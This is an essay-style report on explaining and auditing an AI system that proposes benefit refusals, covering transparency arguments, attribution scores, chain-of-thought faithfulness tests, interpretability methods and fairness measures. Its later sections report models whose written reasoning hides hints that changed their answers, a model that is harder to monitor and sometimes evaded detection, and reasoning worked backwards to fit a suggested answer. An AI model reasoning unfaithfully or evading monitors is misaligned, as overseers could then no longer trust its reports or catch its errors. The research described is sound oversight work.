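In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), Bram Vaassen starts from the person affected, arguing that people shape their lives by learning what causes the things that happen to them. A claimant who knows she was refused because of a missing payslip can ask her employer for a copy. If she was refused because of her savings, she can plan for the months until she has spent them. If she learns only that she was refused, she has to guess why. Hearing that the system is right 98% of the time doesn't help her, and she would have the same complaint even if it were always right.

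This seems to be the best argument for giving claimants an explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone must understand the network. Vaassen's argument is about causes, and people can know a cause without knowing the mechanism, as anyone who uses a light switch does. A caseworker can add the payslip, run the claim again and see whether the proposal changes. This method fails when a refusal depends on small contributions from fifty details, because no single change may reverse it. In that case complexity harms the claimant, and Rudin's advice to use a simpler model looks better.

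### Reliability instead of understanding

Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine manages without this kind of understanding. Buijsman (2023) recounts his examples in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, though the reasons remain uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments based on convincing but false theories. Clinical trials are a better guide than theories, and London thinks people should judge algorithms in the same way. For the benefit office, a few thousand carefully rechecked claims would be better evidence than a plausible explanation of how the system reaches its decisions.

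Buijsman objects that aspirin is a treatment, not a decision. A doctor may not know why aspirin works, but she can say why she prescribed it to this patient, and her colleagues can judge her reasons. A system that proposes refusals is comparable to the doctor rather than to the aspirin. London could answer that the doctor's reason is itself aspirin's track record with similar patients, and Buijsman grants that reliability may be what we value in doctors too. A bigger problem with applying the comparison to the benefit office is that no patient has a right that aspirin will work for her, whereas every entitled claimant has a right to her money. The office therefore can't justify a wrongful refusal to the claimant by pointing out that it treats most people correctly.

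Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) base a more general argument on *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say why the process is reliable. In their version, doctors can justifiably trust an opaque system if there is enough evidence that it is reliable, such as tests and a history of successful use. They add that explanation tools don't solve the problem of opacity. If you need tool P to understand system A, you also need a reason to trust P, and if that reason is another tool, you need a reason to trust that one too.

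Buijsman replies that the questions can end. Many explanation tools are ordinary programs that engineers can read, and people can check some of the tools' results directly. If a tool reports that £50 less income would have turned a refusal into a grant, anyone can enter the lower figure and see whether the decision changes. He accepts that no such tool yet makes a whole system transparent.

The more serious difficulty is deciding which reliability counts. In an invented example, 20 of the day's 1,000 proposals are wrong, and all 20 are among the 40 for claims that include a handwritten payslip. The system is right 98% of the time overall, half the time for people with handwritten payslips, and always for everyone else. Every output belongs to many classes of cases with different success rates, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the generality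 problem.

The office can calculate a separate rate for handwritten payslips only if someone thinks to do so. An engineer who knows that the supplier trained the document reader on printed forms will think of it quickly. Some knowledge of how the system works therefore improves the evidence of reliability, even if that evidence is what finally justifies using the system.

### Whether the demand is a double standard

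Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that science involves uncertainty even without AI, because generalising from observations can always go wrong. He suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's output may be asking too much. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, notes that we don't understand how humans make decisions either.

People can't always report their own reasons either. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Similarly, a caseworker who says he refused a claim because of an unclear tenancy agreement may really have refused it because he disliked the tone of the claimant's letter. If the office accepts his decisions without examining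 his brain, one could argue that it shouldn't demand more of software.

One answer is that people can be questioned and held to what they say. A supervisor can ask the caseworker why the same tenancy agreement was good enough yesterday, and the caseworker can promise to treat the two alike from now on. His mistakes also stay fairly contained because other caseworkers have different blind spots, whereas a single model applies its blind spots to every claim.

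AI systems can also be held to a lower standard than humans. Walmsley reports that some courts did not let defendants cross-examine COMPAS as they could have cross-examined a human witness.

The charge works against anyone who demands *full* transparency, which no caseworker could provide either, but not against the demand that every refusal come with reasons someone can check, because many legal systems already require that of officials. Peters is also writing about science, where another laboratory can often repeat a doubtful result, whereas a claimant can't check a decision by taking her claim to a second benefit office.

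### Learning the system as a handler learns a dog

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people approach opaque systems as handlers approach working dogs. A handler can't see into her dog's mind, and the dog sometimes disobeys, but she learns when it is likely to. Wood thinks familiarity matters more than transparency. He notes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

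Wood writes mainly about soldiers, but an office could follow most of his advice. Future handlers take part while engineers are still training the system. They see what it learns from and what mistakes it makes, and they try to trick it. Once it is in use, they decide whether it suits each situation, are responsible for the result, and help with repairs. In the benefit office, caseworkers would spend some weeks before the launch testing the system on the strangest claims they could remember. This would teach them more than an overall success rate, because they would find particular weaknesses, such as the trouble with handwritten payslips.

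Wood describes several ways in which the comparison fails. A dog's mistake usually concerns one situation, but an AI system's mistake may be a sign of a fault that will recur elsewhere, and in networked systems the fault can spread to many machines. He also accepts that familiarity doesn't automatically make people good at predicting behaviour, and that they need some technical knowledge.

An office raises two more problems. A handler finds out at once when her dog bites someone, but a caseworker who approves a wrong refusal usually hears nothing more about it, so her intuitions go uncorrected and aren't very reliable. The supplier can also replace the model over a weekend, and a caseworker with two years' experience of the old version may then be confidently wrong about the new one, which can't really happen with a dog. The proposal could still work if the office regularly shows caseworkers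 which of the model's proposals were wrong and gives them time to practise with each new version.

### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that some decisions need an explanation but concludes that machine learning shouldn't make them at all. For him, the need for an explanation comes from the decision and not from whoever makes it. When his daughter hits her brother, he demands a reason, and when she suddenly starts dancing, he doesn't. A program that plays the board game Go can leave its moves unexplained, but a refused loan needs an explanation whether a person or a machine refused it. His dilemma concerns decisions like the loan:

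1. The explanation is there so that a person can accept, challenge or overrule the decision.
2. To do that, she has to check whether the considerations behind it were acceptable.
3. She can check this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable.
4. If she does know, an engineer can write them into an ordinary program, and machine learning is unnecessary.
5. If she doesn't know, she can't check the explanation, and it is useless for this purpose.

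Suppose the explanation for a refused loan is that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The loan officer can see that these are bad reasons, just as she can see that low debts and a high income compared with rent are good reasons to approve a loan. But Robbins says that if the officer already knows which reasons are good, the bank could have written a program that used debts, income and rent in the first place. For step 5, he imagines a program that paints a modern picture and explains every brushstroke. There is no agreed list of good reasons for a brushstroke, so nobody could use the explanation to reject one.

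Step 4 is the weak one. Buijsman points out that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down rules for making it. We can recognise a cat, or tell whether someone drives well and for the right reasons, but nobody has managed to write complete instructions for doing either. People can also know which considerations matter without knowing how much each one matters. The loan officer may be sure that debt and income are relevant and still need data on thousands of past loans to weigh them.

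Step 3 also requires more than the person needs. A caseworker who can't list everything relevant to fitness for work still knows that a surname isn't relevant, and she can reject an explanation just because it relies on one.

An explanation may reveal a good consideration that nobody had thought of. Robbins discusses a medical program that bases a diagnosis on a patient's exact eye colour. Researchers should then test whether eye colour indicates the disease, and if it does, doctors or an ordinary program can use it from then on. Until they have tested it, the explanation can't justify the diagnosis. This is a good answer, but the benefit office has to be stricter. If the system's outputs show that people who apply on Sunday nights are usually not entitled, the office can't refuse anyone for applying then, because the law doesn't mention it.

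Robbins's argument works well for the parts of benefit law that set exact limits. If parliament has set an income limit, an ordinary program can compare the claimant's income with it, and nobody should train a network to do this. A network is useful where people can recognise the right answer but can't write rules for finding it, as when reading a blurred payslip. So the office could have a network read the income from the payslip, ask the claimant to confirm the figure, and use ordinary code to apply the limit. The explanation for a refusal would then be one number and one rule, both easy to check.

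Caseworkers can't write complete rules for some questions, such as whether two people who share a flat live as a couple. But they can usually explain what counts for and against each answer in a particular case, and the office would do better to leave the decision to them.

### When capabilities and effects are enough

The tracing condition requires understanding the system's capabilities and effects, but not its mechanism. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people can understand what a system does without understanding how it does it.

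Kroll thinks that whoever builds or uses a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and that other people can examine that decision through the system's goals, inputs, outputs and effects. He considers complexity a choice too, since engineers give robust guarantees of safety for aircraft, which are very complex. If an organisation uses a system it cannot show to be adequate, he calls this malpractice rather than inscrutability.

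That is convincing when someone can check the results independently, when new cases resemble the tested ones, when the system stays the same between tests, and when a person can stop a wrong output before it does damage. Robbins's example of a program that identifies cancerous moles from photographs meets most of these conditions. A positive result leads only to a biopsy, which shows whether the program was right. But a missed cancer triggers no biopsy, and Robbins notes that such a program performed poorly on dark skin. Testers can discover this poor performance by comparing results between groups of patients, without explaining any single diagnosis.

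Wood and Rebera show how much the last condition matters. Suppose a security system wrongly marks an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who checks the video and sees no weapon can correct the mistake. If the same software controls a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, it may kill him before anyone can intervene. The guard and the weapon's commander know equally little about how the software works internally, but only the commander urgently needs to know more or use a different weapon.

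Knowing how a system works matters most in situations that nobody has tested. Suppose parliament raises the income limit. If the limit is a number in a table, an engineer can change it and predict the result. If the network has learned the limit from old decisions and the limit is spread across its weights, nobody can predict what the system will do under the new law until the supplier has adapted it and the office has tested it again. The manager has to know which of these two systems she has bought, though she doesn't have to understand every weight.

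### What each person needs to know

An explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. Robbins mentions a program that marks the parts of a brain scan that contributed most to a diagnosis. These marks may help a doctor, but most patients would learn nothing from them. A workable rule is to give each person the information that could change the decision they have to make.

| Person | What they decide | What they need to know |
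|---|---|---|
| Operator (caseworker or manager) | Whether to rely on the system, override it or switch it off | What it is for, how often it fails on each kind of claim, what nobody has tested, and when the supplier changes it |
| Affected claimant | Whether to accept the decision, correct a fact or appeal | That the office used an AI system, which facts and rules led to the decision, what would have changed it, and who can overturn it |
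| Investigator | What caused a wrong output and what to repair | The exact input, the version and instructions in use, and a record of each step, with access to the model's internals if these don't settle it |
| Auditor | Whether the system meets a stated standard | The standard, the results for many claims and different groups, and the internals where outside tests can't answer the question |

The claimant's row draws heavily on Walmsley, who argues that where people can't understand how a system works, they should at least be able to contest what it produces. Contesting a decision is only a real alternative if the claimant knows enough to say what is wrong with it. An appeal form with an empty box for "reasons" won't help someone who doesn't know why the office refused her. Whether the explanation she gets is true, and whether explanations help caseworkers notice errors, are separate questions.

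### Legal duties to inform and explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers some of this. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers have long argued over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* mentions the view that it doesn't. Walmsley quotes the passage that most clearly promises "an explanation of the decision reached", but it is in Recital 71, and recitals aren't binding by themselves. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). It held that the person is entitled to an intelligible explanation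 of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

The benefit office may still be subject to these rules even if a caseworker signs each decision. In 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An office is in a similar position if its caseworkers sign nearly everything the system proposes. The European Commission proposed a new wording of Article 22 in November 2025, so the office should check which text is in force.

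The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess entitlement to benefits. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for operators to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that cover accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Article 86 lets a claimant ask the authority for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, but neither article requires anyone to explain the network's weights.

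These duties are not yet fully in effect. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems like the benefit office's. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it may be of little use to claimants before then.

Kroll doubts that an individual right to an explanation achieves much, because it leaves out effects on whole groups. Suppose the system refuses claimants from one district twice as often as equally entitled people elsewhere, usually over a small gap in their papers that it accepts in other people's claims. Each refused claimant could receive a correct explanation about a missing document without being able to tell from it that the system treats their neighbours the same way.

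## Getting an explanation and testing whether it is true

Suppose the office refuses a claim and gives a missing payslip as the reason. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what produced the output, rather than something that merely could have. A missing payslip is nearly always a plausible reason because offices often refuse claims for it. The claimant can't tell from reading the explanation whether it is faithful. If it isn't, she may spend two weeks getting a payslip from a former employer and then be refused again.

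The office could calculate how much each part of the file mattered, read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or have researchers examine the network's internal values. In each case, someone can check the explanation by changing the thing it names and seeing whether the output changes.

### Scores for how much each input mattered

A common way of scoring inputs comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payment among players who had earned it together. Let the players join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. For an AI system, the inputs are the players and the output is the payment:

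score of input i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here S is the set of inputs that came before i, and v(S) is the system's output when the inputs in S have their values from the actual claim and every other input has a baseline value, such as "document supplied".

Two hypothetical systems give each claimant's file a refusal score, where 100 means refusal and 0 means a grant. One claimant's file lacks both a payslip and a tenancy agreement.

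| File | System A: refuses if both are missing | System B: refuses if either is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 0 |
| Only the payslip missing | 0 | 100 |
| Only the tenancy agreement missing | 0 | 100 |
| Both missing | 100 | 100 |

If system A starts with a complete file, removing the payslip changes nothing, and then removing the tenancy agreement adds 100. In the other order, removing the payslip adds the 100. Each absence therefore scores 50 on average. The two scores add up to 100, as they should, but supplying either document alone would completely reverse the decision. A claimant who reads "payslip 50, tenancy agreement 50" would probably think she needs both.

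Under system B, whichever document is removed first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each absence again scores 50. This claimant does need both documents. The scores correctly divide the credit for the refusal under both systems, but she can't use them to work out which documents to send.

Calculating the scores exactly requires the output for every combination of inputs, which for 20 inputs means more than a million runs, so tools such as the widely used SHAP only estimate them. Someone also has to choose the baseline, because it is hard to say what a claim looks like "without" an income. The software might put in an average income or incomes from other claims, and different substitutes can give different scores.

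### Proofs and tests that count against the scores

The problem with the two documents is one case of a more general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied scoring methods that are complete and linear. *Complete* means that the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. *Linear* means that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part of the input along the way.

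"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which score how much each input feature contributed to a model's output, can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves. The proof applies to moderately rich classes of models, which easily include neural networks. It covers using these methods to find features the model shouldn't rely on, such as snow in the background of wolf photographs, and to tell people what to change to get a different decision.

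The theorem shows that the scores can mislead, but not that they do so for every model. If a system adds up weighted inputs, like the toy system with w₁ and w₂, the scores describe it exactly. They become hard to interpret when the effect of one document depends on another. The proof holds even as models improve, though people can still argue about how often systems in use behave as badly as it allows.

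Some scoring methods have also failed a simple test. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined methods that mark the most important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, so the marks should have changed drastically. With some methods the marks hardly changed, so those marks revealed little about what the network had learned. The office could ask its supplier to run the same test.

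Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the claimant, that takes two extra runs, one with a payslip added and one with a tenancy agreement. When a file contains 200 details, scores may still help a caseworker decide what to try first, but the caseworker should test the change before telling anyone what to send.

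### The hint test for written reasoning

A caseworker can read a reasoning model's written working, its *chain of thought*, without any special tool. The answer depends on this working to some extent, because it becomes part of the model's input. To find out how much, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' working short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they found how much the answer depended on the working varied substantially between tasks.

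Even if the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning can leave out something that influenced both. The hint test looks for such omissions:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted one, count the hint as having influenced it.
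4. In those cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of acknowledged hints divided by the number that changed the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in 2025 on two models, with six kinds of hint and questions from two standard sets, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, so someone reading Claude's reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in three out of four cases. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. When training rewarded the models in a way that made them use hints more, their reasoning mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

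Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. The hints that added text changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate, and the kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. The low rate for earlier answers is a problem for the benefit office, because its files often contain an earlier decision.

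DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge, itself a language model, counted more things as an acknowledgement. The increase therefore doesn't show that reasoning became much more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

The choice of judge greatly affects the measured rate. Young also scored the same cases by searching for key phrases and sending only the unclear ones to a panel of three models. That raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), is about this problem. The problem arises partly because reasoning can mention the professor's opinion in passing and then present another argument as decisive. Whether that counts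 as an acknowledgement depends on the definition, so a faithfulness rate means little unless the supplier also states how it counted acknowledgements.

Chance may also affect the results, because Young ran each version of a question once and answers sometimes change between identical runs. If 1% of runs switched to the hinted answer by chance (an invented figure), that would account for about 60 of the 650 switches in the 5,976 runs with the hint about an earlier conversation. Reasoning isn't unfaithful when it omits a hint that had no effect, so the true faithfulness rate for that hint may be somewhat higher than 35.5%.

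All of these hints pointed to wrong answers, so the rates may not apply to helpful hints. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Using the test on benefit claims

The office could run its own version by taking 500 old claims that the system proposes to grant, adding a note to each saying that an earlier caseworker found the claimant evasive, and running them again. In a hypothetical result, 40 proposals become refusals, and the reasoning mentions the note in 25 of them. In the other 15, a caseworker would read a coherent argument about savings or rent and would not learn that the note had changed the outcome.

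Which text the caseworker sees also matters. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but that alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large. Some providers show customers only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so an office that wants to use the reasoning as evidence should make sure its contract gives it the full text.

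Models sometimes reason unfaithfully even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. The office could ask whether a claimant's income is above the limit, and in a separate run whether it is at or below the limit. If the model answers yes both times and gives a calculation for each, at least one of the calculations is wrong, and something other than the income may be deciding the answer. In the paper's tests, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely faithful.

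### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a *monitor* as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that people can block an output or examine it more closely. A monitor can catch a good deal even if the reasoning leaves things out, although the paper warns that monitoring is not a complete solution. *Monitorability* is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect behaviour they would want to know about.

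In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card, OpenAI's longer safety report on the model, describes the decrease as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so.

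OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests of that kind, that it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its other evaluations. A model can behave better while being harder to check, but the evidence of its good behaviour then has to come from something other than its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

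Network design may make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass internal values through the same layers repeatedly, so more computation can happen without producing text. The safety experts quoted there worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until no readable steps were left. That is a forecast, but it is a reason for an office not to rely entirely on written reasoning for its explanations.

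OpenAI's tests covered sabotage and deliberate underperformance, so they don't show how often Astra's reasoning would leave out an ordinary influence on a benefit decision, such as the earlier caseworker's note. The office would have to measure that itself and repeat the hint test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's computation instead of its text. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its values hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, addresses this with a *replacement model*, which swaps part of the network for a more interpretable component trained to give approximately the same results. The component's units, called *features*, often correspond to one recognisable concept. Researchers can then graph which features affected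 which others in producing a particular output.

The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers still have to check it against the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly added "Austin", and the graph suggested that it got there partly through a "Texas" step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the output became "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the original model used this step.

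The same method showed that the model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 differed from how it had calculated the sum. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another calculated in parallel that it must end in 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens.

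Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. Training adjusted its weights to make its answers more accurate, which taught it to add, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. If they are right, the problem isn't limited to arithmetic. A model trained on thousands of refusal letters could produce a standard refusal letter whatever had led to the refusal.

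In another case, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The researchers told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and giving the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When they suggested a different final answer, the written calculation consistently led to that one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the model kept getting 8 whatever they suggested. A hint test can show that a suggestion changed the answer and that the written reasoning didn't mention it, but here the researchers could also see how the suggestion produced a false intermediate step.

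### How much of a model these methods cover

Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also holds fixed the part of the network that determines which earlier words affect later ones, so it couldn't explain why the model used the suggested answer of 4, which is what an investigator would most want to know.

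A newer method reads internal values as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. Let h be the list of internal values at some layer and h_final the list at the last layer. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

which describes how a small change in h affects the last layer, at that point in the text or later. They average over a thousand varied prompts to separate what a set of values generally makes the model likely to say from what it happens to do in one text. Multiplying the current h by J, and then applying the model's usual last step from internal values to words, gives a ranked list of the words that the model is disposed to produce.

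When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" appeared high on the list just before the model answered. They replaced the part of its internal values that represented soccer with the part for rugby, and it answered "Rugby". Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is useful because outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Claude without Anthropic's help.

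The lens describes only a small part of the model's internal values, never more than 10% of their variance. But that part was unusually important for what the model could report. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of each concept into the part that the lens describes and the remainder. Swapping the first part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

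A concept can affect the model's output even when the corresponding word isn't on the list. In one experiment, the model read a passage about past events and predicted the next word in the right tense, but "past" didn't appear on the list. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear as the model read the same passage. The tense affected the output both times. Similarly, a claimant's surname could influence a refusal without any word about her origin appearing on the list.

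Neither figure measures how much of a model's behaviour these methods can explain. The quarter refers only to prompts that some researchers chose to try, so it doesn't imply that the methods could explain 250 of the day's 1,000 proposals. Explaining 10% of the variance could matter a lot for one task and hardly at all for another. For now, the methods are better suited to investigating a few puzzling cases than to explaining each refusal, and they need access to the model's internals that an office may not have.

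### Changing the stated cause

Whatever the source of an explanation, it should predict what the system does when someone changes the cause it names. For a refusal blamed on a missing payslip, the office could proceed as follows:

1. Run the original claim ten times and count the refusals.
2. Add a genuine payslip, leave everything else alone, and run it ten times again.
3. Replace the payslip with a page that shouldn't matter, such as a bus timetable, and run it ten more times.
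4. Remove the payslip from a similar claim that the system proposes to grant, and see whether it now proposes a refusal.

Suppose each claim is run ten times, and the system refuses the original all ten times, the version with the payslip once, and the version with the timetable all ten times. A prediction based on the explanation has then proved correct when it could easily have failed. If the timetable had worked as well as the payslip, the system would probably have been responding to the number of pages. The repeated runs matter because a single change from refusal to grant could be random.

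A failed prediction doesn't always show that the explanation is false. System B refuses a claim if either document is missing. A claimant who lacks both will still be refused if she adds only the payslip, even though the missing payslip was a real ground for refusing her, so the tester has to supply the documents together as well as separately. It can also be difficult to change only one thing. If a tester lowers the income on a payslip but not on the bank statement, the system may react to the mismatch instead of the lower income.

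An explanation that passes the test may not give the only cause. System A refuses a claim only if both documents are missing, so "refused because the payslip was missing" passes, and so does the same sentence about the tenancy agreement. The result also applies only to the claim and the version of the model tested. A missing payslip may decide this case but play no part in the next refusal, even if both letters give it as the reason.

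A false account of the *mechanism* can pass too. The model's schoolbook description of adding 36 and 59 correctly predicts that changing 59 to 58 will change the answer to 94. Testing every pair of two-digit numbers would reveal nothing wrong with the description as long as the model added correctly. The researchers could show that the model used a different method only by changing features inside the network. This doesn't matter to most claimants, who need to know which facts decided their case, but it matters more to an engineer who has to predict how the system will handle a kind of claim it hasn't been tested on.

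A faithful explanation can contain a bad reason. If the system refuses a claim because of the claimant's surname, and changing the surname reverses the refusal, the explanation "because of her surname" passes the test even though the refusal is unlawful.

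## Setting up an audit: the question, the standard and the access

A system that refuses one claimant because of her surname may be doing the same to hundreds of others, or to nobody else. To find out, someone has to audit the system, which means examining many claims against a stated standard and reporting the result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as systematic, independent and based on evidence, and distinguishes *auditability* from explainability. People can audit a system that nobody can explain, as long as its owner has kept the necessary documents, data and logs. If the benefit office deletes each file after 30 days, no auditor can check last spring's refusals, however simple the model was.

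Before any testing begins, someone has to choose what to examine, which standard to apply, who will do the audit, and what the auditor may see and use. Each choice can change the finding.

### A statement that could turn out to be false

No auditor can answer the question "is the system ethical?" as it stands. A statement like this one is easier to work with:

*Between January and June, version 3 of the system sent sound claims from people born abroad for manual checking at most 2 percentage points more often than sound claims from everyone else.*

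It gives a period, a version, two groups of people, an outcome and a limit, so evidence could show that it is false.

An audit also needs a clear definition of "the system." In 2023 Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing language models at three levels: the company that develops the model, the model, and the application built on it. For the benefit office, these are the supplier's procedures for testing and releasing models, the language model, and the installed system with its document reader and the office's own instructions. A good result at one level is only weak evidence of good results at the others.

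*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) audited 17 language models for authoritarian leanings, then repeated some of the tests with a system prompt, a set of instructions that an operator places before the user's input. The prompt told the models to promote authoritarian views secretly, and 15 of the 17 then agreed more with authoritarian statements. An auditor who tested the models only without the prompt would have missed this change. Similarly, if the office adds "be strict with incomplete files" to its instructions, the supplier's audit no longer covers the system the office uses.

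The office probably needs an audit before the launch, one after it, and another whenever the supplier changes the model. Auditing before the launch can prevent harm, but the auditor has only old or invented claims to test. The later audit can use real claims, though some people may already have lost money by the time the auditor reports.

### Fair by one measure and unfair by another

Suppose the office also uses its system to flag claims that seem to contain errors. A caseworker checks each flagged claim by hand, which delays payment by three weeks. An auditor compares 1,000 claims from each of two groups (all the numbers are invented):

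| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that contain errors | 500 | 200 |
| Claims with errors that the system flags | 400 | 160 |
| Sound claims that the system flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of errors found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of sound claims wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The system finds errors equally well in both groups, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group. Yet among claimants who filled in the form correctly, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to wait three extra weeks for their money.

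No arithmetic mistake is involved. If e is the share of claims with errors, d the share of those errors that the system finds, and r the share of its flags that are right, then

share of sound claims wrongly flagged = e / (1 − e) × d × (1 − r) / r.

For group A, this is 1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.05. If d and r are the same for both groups but e is different, the share of wrongly flagged claims must also differ, unless the system never flags a sound claim or never finds an error.

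The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, after a dispute about COMPAS's reoffending scores. Verma and colleagues cite an audit by the news organisation ProPublica as having revealed racial bias in COMPAS. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, because black defendants in the data had a higher rate of rearrest.

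A further standard ignores errors. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that US agencies generally treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If "selection" means passing without a manual check, the rates are 50% for group A and 80% for group B, a ratio of 0.625, so the system fails. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb for employment, but the example shows that one set of results can pass two reasonable tests of fairness and fail two others.

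The office could equalise the share of sound claims wrongly flagged by raising the threshold for flagging group A's claims, but the system would then miss more of that group's errors. It could also flag 160 sound claims in group B instead of 40, which would meet the standard without helping anyone. A more accurate system would be better, but its flags could still be right more often for one group than the other. If it found 80% of group A's errors and wrongly flagged only 25 of that group's sound claims, about 94% of its flags would be right for group A, compared with 80% for group B.

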